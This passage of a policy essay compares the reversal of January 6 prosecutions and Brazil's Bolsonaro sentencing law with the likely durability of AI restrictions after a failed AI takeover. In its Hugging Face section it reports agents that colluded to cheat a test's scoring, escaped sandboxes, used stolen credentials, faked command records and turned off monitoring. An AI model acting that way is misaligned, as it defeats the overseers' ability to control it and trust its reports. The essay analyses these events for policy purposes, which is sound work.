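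The legal status of a completed punishment can also change. The Oath Keepers' convictions could be erased because their appeals were unfinished. Joshua James and Brian Ulrich, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and cooperated with prosecutors, kept their convictions. Mehta said the government had not justified this "inequity."

The Justice Department used the completed record as a reason to drop the Oath Keepers case. It told Mehta that the public's interest had "fully vested" because the two trials had produced more than 15,000 pages of transcripts and over 700 exhibits, which dismissal would not erase. Mehta replied in his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that dismissal would still erase the judgments that the defendants had broken the law. Brendan Ballou, a former prosecutor who resigned over the pardons, took some comfort from the record, saying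 in Axios' *Jan. 6 prosecutions are over, but the fight lingers* (2026) that Trump was "not successfully erasing" it. Both men are right, since readers can still learn what Rhodes did even though the law no longer treats him as guilty of it.

The first two explanations together fit the table best. Most reversals happened where someone wanted to end a response and could do so without much help. The main exceptions are the state elector cases and Colorado's ban on Trump. Courts ended most of those over evidence, procedure or constitutional law, and several of the judges had no apparent interest in helping Trump.

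### Why the next government cannot undo the reversals

Presidents can usually restore what their predecessors cancelled. Lowande and Poznansky give the example of a rule against funding foreign organisations that provide abortions. Ronald Reagan introduced it, Bill Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Barack Obama reversed it again, Trump expanded it and Biden ended it. Policies on January 6 defendants cannot switch back and forth like this.

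Completed pardons and dismissals with prejudice are both final. No state could have brought its own charges over the attack on the Capitol, because Washington is not in a state. A Democrat who becomes president in January 2029 could rehire prosecutors, restore the Justice Department's database and condemn the pardons, but could not return anyone to prison for the offenses Trump pardoned.

Some judges tried to keep later prosecution possible. In January 2025 the government asked to dismiss the case against Vitali GossJankowski with prejudice, but the judge dismissed it without prejudice, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Opinion* explains. Kelly declined to do the same for the Proud Boys leaders in 2026. He thought that letting a new president revive the charges years later would invite the repeated prosecution that the rule on dismissals is meant to prevent. His reasoning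 is sound as a protection for individuals, including people whom a future government might prosecute unfairly, but it also allows a government to close a case that its successor can never reopen.

A long prison sentence therefore lasts only if no president cuts it short. An 18-year sentence like Rhodes's would have run through four presidential inaugurations. If, for illustration, each new term brought a one-in-ten chance of clemency, the sentence would have about a 66 percent chance of surviving all four (0.9⁴). Rhodes's chance of clemency was far higher than one in ten as soon as Trump won.

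The rule that pardons are final also protects people whom Trump wants to punish. Biden's pardons for the select committee's members are as final as Trump's pardons for the rioters, if courts agree that Biden validly issued them. Without this rule, each new president could threaten to prosecute anyone the last one had pardoned.

### Brazil after January 8, 2023

Brazil faced a similar attack two years later and kept its former president out of office. On January 8, 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had narrowly lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, stormed government buildings in the capital, Brasília. That June, Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030. The court based the ban on a 2022 meeting where he told foreign diplomats that the voting system was unreliable, so it did not have to decide what role he played in the riot. In September 2025,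 977 days after the attack, a Supreme Court panel convicted him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months.

Bolsonaro's allies then looked to Congress for relief. In December 2025 both chambers passed the Dosimetry Law, named after the calculation of sentences. According to *Lei da Dosimetria* (Martins, 2026), the law changes how courts combine the penalties for two of Bolsonaro's crimes and lets prisoners move to less restrictive conditions sooner. Lula vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode him, and the Supreme Court suspended the law while reviewing its constitutionality.

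On December 6, 2026, the court reached a majority for upholding the law, with six of its ten justices in favour (Dominican Republic Post, *Brazil Supreme Court backs law that could slash Bolsonaro’s prison sentence*, 2026). The remaining justices have until December 15 to vote, and the suspension continues until then. Those who have voted can still change their votes. Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who presided over Bolsonaro's trial, has indicated that courts would consider reductions case by case. Bolsonaro, who is 71 and in poor health, is serving his sentence under house arrest. The law could also help others convicted over the attack (Pugliesi, *STF forma maioria pela Dosimetria que beneficia Bolsonaro*, 2026).

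Lula's party called the decision a setback, though some analysts thought settling the matter could make it easier for him to govern in his fourth term, according to la diaria's *El Supremo Tribunal Federal brasileño validó una ley* (2026). Brazil's reversal has been slower and smaller than the one in the United States. It required votes in both chambers of Congress, a veto override and a court's approval, and it would shorten sentences without cancelling convictions.

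The ban is a plausible reason, because it kept Bolsonaro from running in 2026 and regaining the powers of the presidency. But Lula's victory mattered too, since a president allied with Bolsonaro could have tried to pardon him. Brazilian courts also have more control over clemency than American courts do. In 2023 Brazil's Supreme Court annulled a pardon that Bolsonaro had given a congressman the year before, which no American court could easily have done.

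### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table covers one country and fewer than 20 responses, many of which affected one another. Trump's 2024 victory alone explains the end of Smith's case, the pardons and the later dismissals. These are better understood as results of one election than as separate tests of a theory. If Kamala Harris had won, most of the participants' convictions would probably still stand, and the president's pardon power would have looked unimportant.

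US presidents also rarely return to office after losing an election. Before Trump, only Grover Cleveland had done so, in 1892, and he had not been accused of trying to stay in office illegally. Trump had an unusual combination of a personal motive to undo the responses to January 6 and legal power to act on it. What happened to those responses may therefore be better evidence of how accountability holds up under severe pressure than of how long it normally lasts.

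The day counts for measures still in force are minimums. The Electoral Count Reform Act looks much more durable than the prosecutions, but as of December 6, 2026, it had been law for 37 fewer days than passed between the attack and the pardons.

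## Would restrictions after a failed AI takeover attempt last?

Some writers on AI risk think an AI system might try to seize power before it is capable enough to succeed. They argue that its failure would push governments and companies to adopt restrictions that make a second attempt harder. They call such an event a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe.

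For a failed AI takeover attempt to lead to lasting restrictions, people have to recognise it as a takeover attempt, someone has to adopt restrictions, and the restrictions have to stay in force and keep working. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the one before it had succeeded, the chance of all three would be about 34 percent (0.7³).

Responses to January 6 failed mostly at the last step, staying in place, which writers on warning shots have discussed least. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses in detail what would provoke a response. It asks only in its closing lines what separates policies that move towards effective governance from those that backtrack, and it leaves the answer to future research.

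### Recognising the attempt

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that failed AI takeover attempts are more probable than people used to think, though it does not claim they are likely. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that there would be no failed attempts to learn from, because a dangerous system would hide its aims until it could win. The post gives several reasons to doubt this. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so a system that expects to lose its current goals might act early and clumsily. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system might be very good at hacking and still misjudge whether it could keep what it had taken. And if progress is slow, there is more time for things to go wrong before a system is strong enough to succeed.

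A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an Alignment Forum discussion, thought that catching a model copying its own weights out of its developer's computers would be a convincing enough warning. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so whoever has them can run it. But the contributor added that some versions of this copying would look harmless, and it might happen too late.

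Pessimists point to how little people have reacted so far. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that around 2010 people said the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 AI systems had done both in laboratory tests, and the public response was "a collective shrug." The tests were artificial and the behaviour was rare, so the results were easy to dismiss. People might then see a later, more competent attempt as old news.

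*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people will not see an incident as a warning unless they already understand the danger. A reader replying to the post drew a comparison with industrial accidents. Investigators usually find that a plant had many near misses before a disaster, and that workers had learned to ignore them because nothing bad followed immediately.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what an incident would need in order to produce an effective response:

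- It has to be plausible, and happen early enough for people to act on it.
- It has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected.
- People have to believe that AI caused it.
- It has to turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more AI for protection.
- Someone has to have a suitable policy ready.

The post finds that commonly discussed disasters would be unlikely to meet all of these. For example, it might be impossible to prove that someone used AI to create a pandemic, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but people already expect such attacks, and companies would offer AI as the defence.

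Those examples mostly involve people misusing AI or armies adopting it. If a system acted against its own developer, the incident would be easier to blame on AI and probably more surprising, so the post's pessimistic conclusion applies less directly to a failed takeover. This is an inference, because the post leaves escaped AI systems for later study.

Evidence would also be harder to get than it was after January 6, because most of the evidence about an AI system's behaviour would be on its developer's computers. Even with all the video of the January 6 attack, the Cline Center took almost two years to classify it as an attempted self-coup.

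### Adopting restrictions

Governments tend to be better at responding to failures than at preventing them. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that an incident could make pauses or mandatory oversight politically possible by demonstrating a problem that had only been predicted. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as once saying that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger." By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

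A shock can also push policy the wrong way. *Warning shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, cites the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite as an event that changed American institutions. It did, but the United States responded by building rockets faster. A government that thought a rival was close to controlling a powerful AI system might react the same way.

COVID-19 is the pessimists' main example of a shock that prompted too little action. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that some scientists suspected a laboratory leak, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few limits. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

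Optimists and pessimists draw much the same practical lesson from these cases, which is to prepare a good policy in advance. The Electoral Count Reform Act supports this advice, because senators already had a draft when the last good chance to pass it came in December 2022.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest event to a failed AI takeover so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access.

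*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised the findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company began shutting them down on July 19.

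The agents were trying to pass a test, not take over, but much of what they did would also be useful in a takeover. They got out of their sandboxes, coordinated without permission and used stolen credentials. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access for the group. Others saw that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another, and the company restarted its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs.

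Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The pessimists had expected companies to play down such incidents. OpenAI did more than they predicted, though it had strong reasons to look responsible after its agents hacked another company.

| Response | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some training | Announced August 18 | Lasted two weeks |
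| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run | In place by August 18 | Lifted August 28 |
| OpenAI's new monitoring and isolation rules | Announced August 18 | No reversal announced |
| House "kill switch" bill | July 23 | Not law before the November election |
| Senate safety bill | Draft reported in September | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| Senate liability bill | By October 1 | Introduced |
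| California's lawsuit | November 16 | Pending |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would monitor all trial-and-error training and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Sol was one of the models involved in the break-in. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and limited that work's internet access.

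The incident was not the only cause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and OpenAI's safety policy called for a pause in that situation.

Politicians also reacted quickly, at least in public. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

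A more ambitious Senate bill, which only reached the draft stage, would have required AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and allowed the commerce secretary to demand proof (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it within a week. By September 29, the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican leading them, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

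The Hugging Face incident may not have been the main reason for the bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher had largely motivated it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed, making it a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from risky practices. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI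 replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

If California wins, OpenAI would need a court's permission to drop the resulting safeguards. But lawsuits are slow, as the damages suits against Trump have shown, and the state could settle for less than it is asking for.

The company acted within weeks, while Congress was still debating a bill. Similarly, after January 6, social media companies banned Trump within days, while Congress took almost two years to rewrite the election rules. But the stalled bill is weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a real attempt to seize power, because the break-in did little visible harm to the public and Congress might move much faster after something more serious.

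### How long AI restrictions have lasted

None of the restrictions in the next table followed an attempted AI takeover, so they are evidence of who can reverse AI restrictions and how easily, but not of how long fear after such an attempt would keep them in place. Durations for measures still in place are counted to December 6, 2026.

| Restriction | Adopted | Reversed or weakened | Days | Who could end it |
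|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI executive order | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 | The president |
| Export-control order on two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 19 | The Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | July or August 2026 | August 28, 2026 | Under 40 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28, 2026 | A successor came out in November 2026 | 34 to 63 | OpenAI |
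| California's law on advanced AI | September 29, 2025 | No | 433 | The state, Congress or the courts |
| New York's law on advanced AI | December 2025 | No, but its duties begin in January 2027 | About 350 | The state, Congress or the courts |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | August 1, 2024 | Postponed before most took effect | None in force | EU lawmakers |

Biden's AI order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share safety test results. Trump revoked it on the day he pardoned the Capitol rioters. He could issue both the revocation and the pardons alone, but the revocation was much less final because a later president could reissue the order. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, also survived under a new name and with a different emphasis.

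After repealing Biden's rules, the Trump administration began restricting particular companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy." On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The administration lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

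Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain while other companies offered models with similar abilities. Rozenshtein criticises it as "standardless" and thinks it rested on disputed technical facts. Both criticisms help explain why the order lasted only 19 days, but it had more effect than its length suggests, because Anthropic accepted new safeguards to end it.

The administration then finished a framework under which companies show the government their most advanced models before release. It calls the arrangement voluntary, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only." The government has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. This suggests that officials could weaken it without anyone outside noticing.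 By contrast, the House select committee's report on January 6 lasted partly because so many people had copies.

OpenAI's own restrictions were also brief. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experiments (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026).

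Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI may have used its short pause well, since it reported that in one test Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI itself decided what had to improve, ran the tests and judged the results. The social media companies also relied on their own judgment when they decided that Trump was no longer too dangerous for their platforms. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to rewrite its safety policy, which could make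 the next pause longer or shorter.

The state laws have lasted better. California's requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's is similar. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. That December Trump signed an executive order meant to override or penalise state rules that his administration considers burdensome, as the law firm DWT (2025) explained. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration mostly depends on courts or Congress to override one. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had raised legal problems with a leaked draft and found the final version nearly the same in substance.

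Congress is the greater danger to these laws. A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Senate's September draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). A federal restriction adopted after an incident could therefore override older state ones. If the federal rule were later repealed or ignored, the states might have no restrictions left.

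European lawmakers delayed some AI restrictions before they took effect. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to start in August 2026. After companies and governments complained that the technical standards were not ready, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already started in August 2025. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the postponement, so the need for broad agreement did not prevent it.

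### Reasons AI restrictions might last longer

The people who attacked the Capitol had a political movement behind them, and its leader became president again. An AI system cannot vote, donate or run for office, and few people would campaign to free one that had tried to seize power. But users do sometimes defend a model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days in response. Those users had no reason to think GPT-4o had attacked anyone, so this is only weak evidence that people would defend a model that had.

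AI systems also lack the legal rights that made the January 6 reversals final. A pardoned person cannot be prosecuted again for the same crime, but a government that lifts a restriction on a model can reimpose it, provided nobody has done anything irreversible in the meantime.

Repeated incidents could make restrictions last. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during tests. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. No similar attack followed January 6 to remind people why the prosecutions mattered, but the Capitol Police budget kept growing, partly because threats against members of Congress continued.

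But people can also get used to incidents, as factory workers do to near misses. This suggests that repeated incidents would do most to keep restrictions in place if each one did more harm than the last or affected people who had felt safe. A steady run of small incidents might make restrictions less likely to last.

Support for AI restrictions crosses party lines. The Republican Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on an AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley and another Democrat, Chris Murphy, also introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Such alliances make it less likely that a new president would treat AI restrictions as the other party's policy and repeal them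 on the first day.

So far, though, the two parties agree more on the problem than on a law to address it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Their agreement is also untested, because no AI system has yet done anything that would help one party and hurt the other.

### Reasons they might not

AI makes a lot of money, so companies have a reason to oppose restrictions for as long as they are in force. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The benefit of restrictions, a lower risk of disaster, is spread across everyone and hard to see. Coffee found that financial rules often weaken under similar conditions.

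Armed forces have their own reasons to resist restrictions. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports that about 80,000 American personnel use Maven, a military system that helps choose targets, and that language models increased its speed fivefold. A military that depends on such tools would probably seek exemptions, and the most capable systems might then remain in use where they are least visible to the public.

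No other country gained an advantage when the United States kept January 6 rioters in prison, but if the United States restricts its AI companies, China's can catch up. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. This argument against restrictions would be weaker if the failed takeover frightened China too, or if the two countries agreed to limits that each could check. It would get stronger the longer only one country kept its limits.

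People might also disagree about what had happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events between July 7 and 13. The agents had been using message boards since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. OpenAI also didn't ask the investigators to judge its safeguards or planned fixes. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry that it had restricted so much, and wanted the kind of access that federal investigators get after a plane crash.

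METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. That would help, but an AI system might falsify the evidence. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts Greenblatt and colleagues studied, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These attempts were easy to spot, and the investigators did not see any agent succeed in changing the original records. But January 6 became a partisan dispute despite thousands of hours of authentic video, and a more capable AI system might leave a record that even experts could not agree on.

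These reasons suggest that an AI restriction would be less likely than the January 6 prosecutions to end in a single day, and more likely to weaken gradually through exemptions, delays and lax enforcement. This judgement is based on only a handful of cases. A failed takeover that killed many people could create much stronger and longer-lasting support for restrictions than any of those cases did.

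### Restrictions that lapse without repeal

An AI restriction can also stop working without being repealed or amended. Biden's order and California's law both define the most powerful models partly by whether training them took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, a model just as dangerous as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is below the threshold.

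OpenAI's monitoring rule avoids this problem because it covers every model at or above a given level of ability, including future ones. But the monitoring may catch less as models improve. Boone reported that Bonta cited two admissions by OpenAI in California's lawsuit. In early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

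Sandboxes have the same weakness. The July agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI has since repaired and strengthened its systems, but a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. The Electoral Count Reform Act is easier to keep effective. The one-fifth of the Senate it requires for an objection will still be 20 senators in 2029, and a crowd will not be far better at breaking into the Capitol than it was in 2021.

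People can also get around a restriction by copying a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. But a rule that only one company or country follows can lose most of its effect once others publish an equally capable model. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, some freely available, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

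A restriction on AI could stop working before it is repealed, so its repeal date is a poor measure of its durability. To keep it effective, regulators would have to test it against current models and win the political argument again each time it needed tightening, while opponents would only have to block an update.

AI systems may also enforce the restrictions on other AI systems. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, because people cannot keep up with the agents' speed. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO." An AI monitor might be persuaded in the same way, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on those evaluations, so this was not tested.
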